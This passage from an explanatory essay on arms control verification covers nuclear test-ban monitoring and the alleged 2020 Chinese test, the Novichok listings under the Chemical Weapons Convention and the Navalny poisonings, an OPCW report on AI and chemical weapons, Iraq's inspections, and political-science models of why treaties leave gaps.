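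The 2026 figure describes what the network as a whole can identify as consistent with a nuclear test, while the 100-ton estimate applies to hard rock on well-covered continents, so the 2026 figure does not mean that the network has become worse since 2002. The United States also has its own sensors, which the 2012 committee judged superior, but they are less useful in a public dispute because much of what they record is secret.

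Newer software can find much weaker signals. Two events at the same place send waves along the same path, so their recordings have nearly the same shape. In waveform cross-correlation, a computer slides an old recording along new data and looks for a match. Kitov reports that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten. Liang cites two experts who say the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. If a state moved to a new site, analysts would not have the old recordings they need for comparison.

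The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases. The 2012 committee thought inspectors would probably find evidence of any explosion above about 100 tons, if they knew where to look and the host did not obstruct them. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

The CTBTO has nevertheless continued to hold practice exercises. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes one that began in October 2026 with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. It was the third of its kind, after exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

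American scientists are also still studying evasion. On 30 September 2026 the US warhead agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion imitated a decoupled test. The 2012 committee had recommended experiments on decoupling in different kinds of rock.

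### Checking a limit of zero

None of these methods is sensitive enough to check the zero-yield standard. During the negotiations, the United States proposed a threshold of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, and Britain proposed 45 kilograms. A 100-ton explosion is more than 2,000 times larger than the British figure, so distant sensors could not have checked either proposal even then.

Very small tests take place underground, usually inside a steel vessel that contains the explosion. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what inspectors could learn by taking measurements beside the vessel months later. When plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive fragments that emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a larger yield leaves more fragments. To estimate the yield, inspectors can therefore compare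 the strength of the fragments' gamma rays with that of a gamma ray from the remaining plutonium.

The host may not tell inspectors how much plutonium the experiment used, how thick the vessel was or how long ago the test took place, which makes the comparison harder. The researchers therefore simulated 66 million measurements with different combinations of these unknowns and trained a machine learning model on 82 of the gamma-ray ratios. The model that worked best builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

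With a threshold of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model correctly classified more than 95 percent of tests that were 100 grams above or below it. With a threshold of 10 kilograms, it missed 2 percent of violations at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 percent of legal tests at 9 kilograms. When the model estimated the yield itself, its average error was 12.4 percent.

These results come from simulations, and the researchers do not expect much real test data to become available. The model also did badly on conditions outside its training range, so it might give a wrong result for an unusual vessel. The simulated detector stood 20 centimetres from the vessel, so the host would have to let inspectors in and show them the right vessel.

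A more basic problem is that the debris reveals the yield, while the zero-yield standard depends on whether the chain reaction was growing. A typical subcritical experiment has a yield equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. If the yield is above a few tens of grams, the reaction must have been growing at some point. Between those values, the yield alone may not show whether the experiment was legal.

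For this reason, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a yield threshold might work better than the present standard. They are fairly confident that a limit of about 1 gram would stop inexperienced states from using such tests to develop new warheads, but less sure how it would affect the programmes of the major nuclear powers. A threshold would give inspectors something they can measure, but it would also legalize some tiny chain reactions that the present standard forbids.

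### The allegations against Russia and China

In 2019 the US government alleged that Russia, and possibly China, had conducted very small nuclear tests in which the chain reaction became self-sustaining. Russia denied it. The US did not publish measurements that outsiders could check, and the absence of a seismic signal does not show whether tests this small took place. The public evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the charge against Russia.

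In China's case there is at least a recorded signal, though its cause is disputed. In February 2026 American officials said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site, and had used decoupling to hide it. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

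The signal had a magnitude of only 2.75. The ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the smallest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly. The formula for hard rock gives a yield of about 5 tons for magnitude 2.75, though seismologists derived it from much larger explosions. Multiplying by the decoupling factor of 20 to 40 for rock gives roughly 100 to 200 tons. The American account is therefore physically possible, but the calculation assumes that the event was a decoupled explosion.

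NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, independently found a signal at the same time. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially in recordings from only one good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The CTBTO detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and said that their cause could not be established from these data alone. It estimated that they occurred about 60 kilometres apart, though analysts cannot locate such weak events precisely. If those locations are right, the single explosion Yeaw described would leave one of the events unexplained.

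Other evidence is no more decisive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in pictures of the site. Kitov used cross-correlation to search three days of data from the surrounding region and found 30 small events, while the CTBTO's standard bulletin listed only one. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Weak signals that resemble explosions are therefore not unusual in this region, and they may well come from chemical explosions. However, analysts had not reviewed Kitov's automatic results, and the method works only near places with earlier recordings.

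The monitoring network cannot settle an accusation about such a small test. If China did conduct one, it could have used the result to check its computer models or develop a small fission weapon. A new type of strategic weapon would change the strategic balance more, but China would need much larger tests to develop one, and the 2012 committee thought monitors would probably detect those.

The site visits that Washington was pressing China to accept in October 2026 might also fail to show whether this event was a nuclear test. Any radioactive xenon and argon, which inspectors would normally look for, would have decayed in the more than six years since. Some caesium-137 would remain from a nuclear test, because its half-life is about 30 years, but inspectors would probably have to find the right cavity and drill into it.

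## Chemical weapons schedules and the Novichok agents

Chemical weapons inspectors work from lists of chemicals, and for the first 23 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention those lists left out most of a group of Soviet nerve agents known as Novichoks. The Convention had always prohibited Novichoks as weapons, but routine monitoring of laboratories and factories follows the lists, so it did not cover the agents that were left out.

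### What the Convention bans and what inspectors check

Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's lists, and waterworks may use as much as they need, but its use as a weapon in Syria broke the Convention, as the magazine Chemistry World pointed out. Because of this rule, the negotiators did not have to foresee every new poison.

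However, inspectors cannot observe intent, and chemical companies handle many toxic substances for ordinary reasons. The three schedules narrow down which chemicals inspectors focus on, and Schedule 1 has the strictest rules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Example | When a government must declare production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and their closest precursors, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Any amount, except in some laboratories making under 100 grams a year |
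| 2 | Risky chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Risky chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year |

Governments must also declare plants that make more than 30 or 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, depending on the chemical. A laboratory making a few kilograms of nerve agent would fall far below either threshold.

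Once a chemical is in Schedule 1, states may make only small amounts of it, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told Chemistry World that these stocks are monitored down to the milligram. Schedule 1 duties apply even to a state that only intends to operate a small production facility, according to *Chemical and biological security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

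Listing a chemical also changes what an accuser has to prove. If a laboratory holds a Schedule 1 chemical that its government should have declared and did not, that is already a violation, whereas if the poison is unlisted, other governments have to argue about its intended use.

Listing the Novichok agents does not expose a state that is prepared to lie, since states write their own declarations. A government with a secret stockpile of Novichok weapons already had to declare it, because the Convention requires states to declare all their chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals in them are listed. Listing mainly helps with activities short of stockpiling, such as research, small production runs and trade.

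### What governments knew before 2018

Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks (the word means "newcomer") during the Cold War under a programme called Foliant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Chemistry World dates the work to the 1970s and 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed.

Its existence was also public, at least in outline. In September 1992 two chemists, Lev Fyodorov and Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that Russia had developed a new and more powerful nerve agent while negotiating a ban. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. Negotiators in Geneva had finished the Convention's text only weeks before the article appeared. They could hardly have listed the new agent, because the article did not give its chemical structure.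 But by the time governments began signing the Convention in January 1993, an insider had warned them that a weapon was missing from its lists.

Mirzayanov also wrote a chapter for a 1995 report by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. According to the Russian defence ministry, as reported by TASS, the report mentioned the name Novichok but gave no data on the substances. Mirzayanov later published chemical structures for the agents in his memoir, *State Secrets*, which sources date to either 2008 or 2009. Governments then had specific chemicals they could propose adding to the schedules.

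In a leaked cable of 3 April 2009, quoted by the blog Moon of Alabama (2018), the State Department gave American diplomats five objectives for a London meeting of the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries that coordinates export controls on weapons materials. One was to avoid "any substantive discussion" of the book. Longer extracts in Moon of Alabama's *Various Secrecy Issues* (2011) show that the diplomats were told to profess "a lack of familiarity with the issue" and to suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals". According to an earlier message, Americans on the technical advisory bodies of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, would need guidance too.

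The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, considered the Novichoks in 2011. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, reports that no information available at the time could scientifically confirm the claims about their origin and properties. Several publications gave chemical structures that contradicted one another. The Board depends on published science and on what governments choose to tell it, and the cable suggests that at least one government preferred not to give it any information.

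### Whether silence was worth its cost

Officials had a reasonable case for keeping quiet. The schedules are public, so listing a nerve agent publishes its structure and officially confirms that it works as a weapon. Mirzayanov's formulas were only one man's claims, and handbooks printed different ones. A terrorist group that read them all could not know which, if any, were right. If officials had discussed the book seriously, they might have helped outsiders identify the real formulas. Delegates often raised this worry in the later debates over the schedules, and in 2018 the Advisory Board asked states to share what they knew in ways that kept the risk of proliferation low.

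The people who would have to deal with an attack had little reliable published information about the agents. When the Board reviewed the literature again in 2018, it found no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, on medical treatment, or on suitable methods of detection and protection. *A-agents, misleadingly known as "Novichoks"* (2023), a review in a toxicology journal, says the scientific literature is very incomplete and sometimes contradictory because research was classified. Some governments may have had better information in secret, but hospitals without access to it could not use it. After 2018 health agencies issued guidance for emergency staff, and researchers published work on detection and decontamination.

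Governments' silence about Novichoks may have kept other states and groups from acquiring them, but it could not keep them from Russia, where they were developed and which Western governments accuse of using them. The case for silence also became much weaker after Mirzayanov published his structures for the agents. By 2009 governments could have given the OPCW their data in confidence without adding much to what a determined reader could already find.

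### From Salisbury to the amendment

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Nine days later Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia rejected as unfounded. On 30 June a second exposure, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed which chemical was used and that it was on none of the schedules. In its reports the OPCW called it only a toxic chemical, and it has generally avoided the word Novichok in official documents.

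In April Guatemala became the first state to suggest changing the schedules. Italy called the unlisted agents a "worrying challenge" to verification, and Russia asked the OPCW's Director-General to draft an amendment. But only a state party can formally propose one, and none did until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal.

An ordinary amendment to the Convention needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, followed by ratification. Changes to the schedules follow a quicker procedure that Article XV sets out for technical matters. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(a) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision that adopted the joint proposal, lists the main steps of this procedure.

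| Step | What happened to the joint proposal |
|---|---|
| A state proposes a change, and the Director-General circulates it | 16 October 2018: submitted |
| The Director-General evaluates it within 60 days | 14 December 2018: no obstacle found |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days | 14 January 2019: adoption recommended |
| States have 90 days to object, and the recommendation stands if none does | 9 April 2019: Russia objected |
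| After an objection, the next Conference of all the parties decides | 27 November 2019: adopted |
| The change takes effect 180 days after formal notification | June 2020: in force |

Costanzi Research, the website of a chemist who studies the schedules, gives the date of entry into force as 7 June 2020, while Kelle gives 20 June. If no state had objected, the proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect that October. Russia's objection therefore delayed the change by about eight months. It could not block the change permanently, because the Conference can decide such matters by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The commissions that served the American and Soviet missile treaties had no way to override a veto.

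Russia had submitted a package of its own on 30 November 2018. It had five parts:

- two narrow groups of Novichoks, which overlapped with the joint proposal
- one further Novichok compound
- a group of carbamates, which are nerve agents of a different chemical type that the United States studied during the Cold War
- 14 other compounds that some publications had linked to the name Novichok

The OPCW's staff concluded that the 14 compounds did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had presented the five parts together, the Executive Council rejected all of them in February 2019. Burundi objected to that decision, so both proposals went to the Conference.

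The package was partly an argument about who had invented the weapon. Russian officials had cited scientific papers and patents that mentioned Novichoks as evidence that Western countries might have developed the agents. When the Director-General asked states for information in 2018, Russia was the only one to publicly acknowledge replying, and its reply included many of these publications. Kelle finds that they don't support the allegation. The patents mostly concern treatments and protective measures and mention Novichoks only in long lists of possible nerve agents. The carbamates, however, did come from American work, and patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s describe them.

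Russia eventually withdrew the 14 compounds and accepted the joint proposal's wider wording for the two overlapping groups. The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. They added four entries to Schedule 1, covering two large families of Novichoks, one additional Novichok and the carbamates. This was the first change to the schedules since the Convention came into force in 1997.

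The OPCW then sent governments guidance on what they had to declare and added reference measurements for some of the new chemicals to its analytical database. The Advisory Board had asked for such data so that laboratories could recognise these agents in a sample.

### Listing a family instead of a compound

An entry in the schedules can name a single compound or describe a family of compounds that share a fixed core but may have different groups of atoms attached at several positions. Changing one of those groups in an individually listed compound produces an unlisted one, whereas a family entry already covers the variations.

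Each of the two families in the joint proposal has four such positions, with up to ten carbon atoms at each. Kelle works out roughly how many compounds this covers. There are 879 possible open chains of one to ten carbon atoms. Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two positions are interchangeable, which leaves 879 × 880 ÷ 2, or 386,760, different pairs. The total is therefore:

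*880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion compounds*

The number of compounds has no upper limit if the count includes salts and compounds whose chains form rings. Almost none of these compounds has ever existed. Russia's original version allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven compounds.

Russia complained that some members of such a broad family might not be very toxic. That is probably true, but it does little harm. SALT II's type rule also covered too much, and it used up places under the Soviet Union's ceiling. Listing a broad chemical family burdens hardly anyone, because the Advisory Board could find no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed. A family that included a common pesticide or medicine would be much harder to defend.

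A broad description can also reveal less than a precise one. The joint proposal had to include example compounds, and its sponsors chose compounds that had the longest permitted chains and had never appeared in the literature on Novichoks. Diplomats confirmed that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the two families, but the proposal did not identify it. This discretion was only partly successful, because Russia's proposal named small, specific compounds and the final list includes them too.

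Families are less convenient for officials to apply. A customs officer who has only a product name on an invoice probably cannot compare the molecule with the family's description, as a chemist could. Researchers have designed software to make the comparison, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, recommends using it alongside more family entries. Kelle notes that governments would still have to agree on how to test and approve such tools.

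### What stayed off the lists

Some Novichoks remained outside the schedules after 2020. Costanzi Research points out that Mirzayanov described another family that neither proposal included. The additional Novichok that Russia had proposed was listed as a single compound, without closely related compounds.

The amendment also added no precursors, the chemicals used to make a Novichok. For several older nerve agents, the schedules list key precursors as well as the finished weapon, which can help monitors notice suspicious production or trade earlier. The Australia Group has since put some Novichok precursors on its export-control list, but that list guides only its members' exports and does not require anyone to declare domestic production. In *Next Steps in Strengthening Controls Over Novichok Agents and Precursors*, a statement to the Conference on behalf of non-governmental groups, Walker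 (2021) praised the 2019 decision but called for tighter controls on both the agents and their precursors.

Some of the omitted chemicals were still subject to some controls, because an older family entry in Schedule 2 was broad enough to include part of what both proposals covered. However, the rules for Schedule 2 are looser than those for Schedule 1, and nobody seems to have written that entry with Novichoks in mind.

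### The poisonings of Alexei Navalny

The new entries had been in force for only a few weeks when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help, and the organisation's laboratories found a nerve agent that was not on the schedules, although it combined features of two of the new entries. *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the 2019 amendment focused on Novichoks with one type of chemical branch, while Navalny was apparently poisoned with an agent that had another. Costanzi Research had recommended wider coverage before the amendment took effect.

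The omission made no legal difference, because the general purpose criterion covers any poison used to harm someone. The attempt to hold Russia to account failed for other reasons. Russia first proposed a visit by an OPCW team, but it never took place, although the Director-General repeatedly said a team was ready. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally put questions to Russia under Article IX of the Convention. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The following month 55 states repeated the request. They could have demanded a challenge inspection, but Kelle doubts that it would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who was responsible, and is certain that it would have divided the members further.

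Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) calls poisoning the highly likely cause of death and says they have reported a Russian breach of the Convention to the OPCW. Russia says he died of natural causes.

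Epibatidine is neither a Novichok nor on the schedules, which name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The accusation therefore rests entirely on the general purpose criterion. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), delivered to the OPCW's Executive Council in March, described epibatidine as a toxic chemical, the term that criterion depends on. At the same meeting, Germany (2026) alleged that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme besides Novichok and asked for answers under Article IX. The European Union later sanctioned six Russian scientists over alleged chemical weapons work that included epibatidine, according to Politis' *EU Sanctions Six Russian Scientists Over Chemical Weapons Programme*.

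States could add epibatidine to Schedule 1, but an assassin needs very little poison and has many to choose from. Kelle argues that no list will ever be complete and that states should instead reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. Diplomats wrote most of the Convention in the 1980s, mainly with armies in mind. The schedules work better against armies because an army needs factories and tonnes of material.

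### AI and the search for new agents

Chemists in a secret state programme took years to develop the Novichoks. AI might shorten such work, and in 2025 the OPCW had 15 experts spend a year studying what AI means for the Convention. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), finds that AI tools can already suggest ways to make a compound and predict its properties, including its toxicity. These tools could help the OPCW anticipate agents outside the schedules, but they could also help others design such agents with less time and expertise.

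The group pays particular attention to automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments and customers can send instructions remotely. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but companies have begun selling the equipment. Inspectors have traditionally looked for signs such as specialised staff and facilities. A weapons programme that rented time in an automated laboratory might show fewer of these signs.

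The report therefore recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs and share it with governments. The suggested signs include unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, sensitive queries made through anonymous connections, and work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. These signs concern people's behavior rather than the compound they have, so they could apply to an unlisted chemical. They would also produce false alarms, since a pharmaceutical company may have good reasons to keep an unusual molecule secret.

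Another recommendation is that the OPCW consider using AI to map chemicals similar in structure to known weapons agents and to look for ways of making those agents from unlisted ingredients. The OPCW could then warn governments about gaps in the schedules, and a government could propose a new entry before anyone used the agent. But the map would also be very useful to anyone planning an attack. The OPCW would face the same choice that governments faced over Mirzayanov's book, but with far more material to keep secret.

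For routine verification, the group proposes a system to read and translate governments' declarations and put them into a searchable database, with experts checking the results. AI might then find inconsistencies that people miss. The system would make existing checks faster and more thorough, but it would not find chemicals that governments don't have to declare. The group also concludes that a single study cannot keep up with the technology and asks the OPCW to keep monitoring it.

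The OPCW may struggle to pay for this work. The report advises it to hire data scientists and software engineers, but in November 2026 the organisation was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the main cause was unpaid American contributions, and that the OPCW might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

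## Whether technology or politics left the gaps open

MIRVs, laboratory work on warheads and the Novichok agents all existed, or were firmly planned, before governments signed the treaties that left them out. These dates do not fit very well with the common explanation that arms control treaties have gaps because weapons technology changed faster than negotiators could respond.

| | Multiple warheads (MIRVs) | Laboratory work on warheads | Novichok agents |
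|---|---|---|---|
| When people knew | US flight tests began in 1968 | The US announced its programme in 1993 | Soviet work in the 1970s and 1980s; press report in 1992 |
| Treaty signed | SALT I, 1972 | Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| Who knew | Both governments and the US Congress | The negotiating governments | Russia in detail, others in outline |
| Why the treaty left it out | Washington wanted to keep its lead, and the two sides' offers did not match | Washington made the work a condition of its support | Russia kept the chemical structures secret |
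| Repair | SALT II, 1979 (never in force); START I, 1991 | None | Partial amendment, adopted in 2019 |

Both superpowers understood MIRVs well in 1972, but in 1993 only Russia knew what the Novichoks were made of. Russia alone was therefore responsible for the Novichok gap at first. Other governments came to share the responsibility after Mirzayanov published the structures and they still preferred not to discuss them.

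The limits of monitoring did matter. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a 1980s paper from a conservative American think tank, says the SALT treaties counted launchers because of these limits, but it does not discuss a ban on flight tests as an alternative. The 1963 test ban's exemption for underground explosions is a better example of a technical obstacle. But the negotiators knew about that obstacle too, and it came from weak sensors, not new weapons.

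### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq's nuclear programme was more of a surprise. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency's inspectors had visited regularly.

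Those earlier inspectors were doing a kind of bookkeeping. Iraq declared its nuclear material, and they checked the records, took measurements, and used seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. The basic sum is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should then hold 110 kilograms. If inspectors find only 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

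Material accounting works only for material that appears in the accounts. Iraq was enriching undeclared uranium in undeclared plants, so the accounts for its declared material could still balance. The IAEA had the right to ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that right to look for a secret plant.

Politics helped make the old system narrow. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany then played a key role in negotiating the inspection rules, which confined routine visits to agreed points in declared plants. Also in 1967, an American official wrote that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but usually needed inspectors to learn what went on inside. In effect, inspectors watched the known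 sites and intelligence agencies were supposed to find any others, but in Iraq the agencies missed the extent of the programme.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones.

| | Older safeguards | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Uranium mines, related research, and production of key equipment such as centrifuge parts |
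| Access | Agreed points in declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere |
| Notice | Mostly scheduled visits | 24 hours, or as little as 2 during a visit to the site |
| Samples | Mainly of declared material | Dust and other traces that may reveal undeclared work |

Under the new rules, inspectors look for signs of a whole programme instead of missing kilograms of nuclear material. But states can refuse the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

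Even in Iraq, the technology that inspectors missed was old. Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, which separates atoms with large magnets, dated from the American bomb project of the Second World War. The United States had published much of the design, and most analysts considered the method obsolete. The surprise was that Iraq had secretly built so much equipment for it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

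If the gaps were mostly visible in advance, something else must explain why governments left them, and political scientists have offered several answers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the point that an arms race is wasteful, since two states could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. Fear of cheating only partly explains why they so rarely do. A state could always dispel that fear by letting in enough inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn things that are useful in a war.

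In the model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal lasts only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, that means:

*chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from arming − cost of arming*

A cheater loses the deal if it succeeds in arming, because the new weapons become known. It also loses the deal if it fails and monitors notice the attempt. Suppose the deal is worth 20 units to the cheater and new weapons are worth 100, while an attempt costs 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of success. To deter cheating, monitors need about a 39 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 20 percent, they need about a 94 percent chance. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

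Access also has an upper limit, because beyond some point inspections expose so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If monitors need a 94 percent chance of detection and the inspected state can safely allow only 80 percent, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

They predict that states will agree without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough, with inspections when these would reveal little beyond compliance, and otherwise not at all. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the first prediction. They limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, and included no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and British officials feared that these would discover how low Britain's military stocks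 had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. Coe and Vaynman describe in an online appendix how American engineers developed an X-ray device for the factory exit. It told the missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister, and revealed little else.

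In Iraq after 1991, nobody found such a solution. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence that it was still hiding something.

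The model accounts well for the launcher freeze, since satellites could see launchers but not the missiles inside. It also fits the 1963 test ban, which covered only the explosions that states could detect without inspections. A limit on laboratory experiments would have sent foreign inspectors into each country's most secret buildings, so the model predicts no such limit. But the American government wanted to keep the experiments regardless of inspections.

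The model does less well with MIRVs. It predicts an agreement without inspections, since each side could still have monitored a flight-test ban in 1969. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it through a deal, at the lowest cost. But Nixon wanted a lead in MIRVs, and it is hard to see why Brezhnev would have granted him one by treaty. Coe and Vaynman also note in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. This is consistent with Kieninger's account of the American offer in 1970 but does not prove it.

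The model explains little about the Novichok case because it concerns what two rivals learn about each other, while the main worry about listing the agents was that terrorists or other states would learn how to make them.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from similar civilian technology, and on how widely armed forces and industry use the underlying technology. Inspectors need more access when a weapon is harder to distinguish, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widely used.

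| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements, and none well verified |

A nuclear plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. States can tolerate this because the inspections reveal little about the rest of their armed forces.

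The study also disputes the usual explanation for why SALT I succeeded after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to changes in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and the military used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on open pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Both changes happened over the same few years, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The 1964 proposal also faced a simpler obstacle, because a freeze would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers.

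This theory explains why launchers were a good thing to count. It does not explain why SALT I did not cover warheads, because missiles with and without MIRVs are both plainly military. It also makes no direct prediction about laboratory work on warheads, since the study classifies weapons rather than experiments.

Chemicals are an unusual case because armies have few uses for chemical weapons, while industry uses chemicals widely. Companies therefore pressed for inspections that would protect their trade secrets, which helps explain why the Convention concentrates on listed chemicals and production thresholds. But the Novichoks had no known commercial use, so they should have been among the easiest agents to list. Secrecy must therefore explain why they were left out.

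The best example of technology getting ahead of verification comes from outside the three cases, but there it prevented a treaty instead of overtaking one. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Washington refused but had trouble devising a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Talks failed then and twice more in the 1980s.

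### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the value of better monitoring technology depends on three things: whether a state can use the new sensor without the other side's permission, whether the inspected state can be sure what the sensor records, and whether new technology also makes things easier to hide.

A sensor that works from outside the country adds no new risk, because a rival would use it with or without a treaty. Inside the country, it matters more whether the hosts can control what is observed. They can fix a camera's resolution and field of view, but they cannot stop a human inspector from looking around or make the inspector forget what he saw. Hosts can therefore find an old device they understand well more acceptable than a better one whose workings are secret.

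This framework predicts success for test bans, because most of the sensors are outside the country being monitored and member states understand the methods well. For missiles, it predicts that limits on warheads will come only when inspectors can count them without learning how they are built, as the covers used under New START allowed. Concealment can also undo earlier progress. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and could use them to hide violations of SALT II.

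Distant sensors help least with small weapons. Chayes (2006) points out that detecting them takes close-in methods such as environmental sampling, and that even 20 kilometres may be too far. Satellite pictures can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government wrongly told the UN Security Council that trucks in Iraq were mobile weapons laboratories. A nerve agent made by the gram is even harder to detect, so better satellites would not have exposed the Novichoks.

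### Who decides what is adequate

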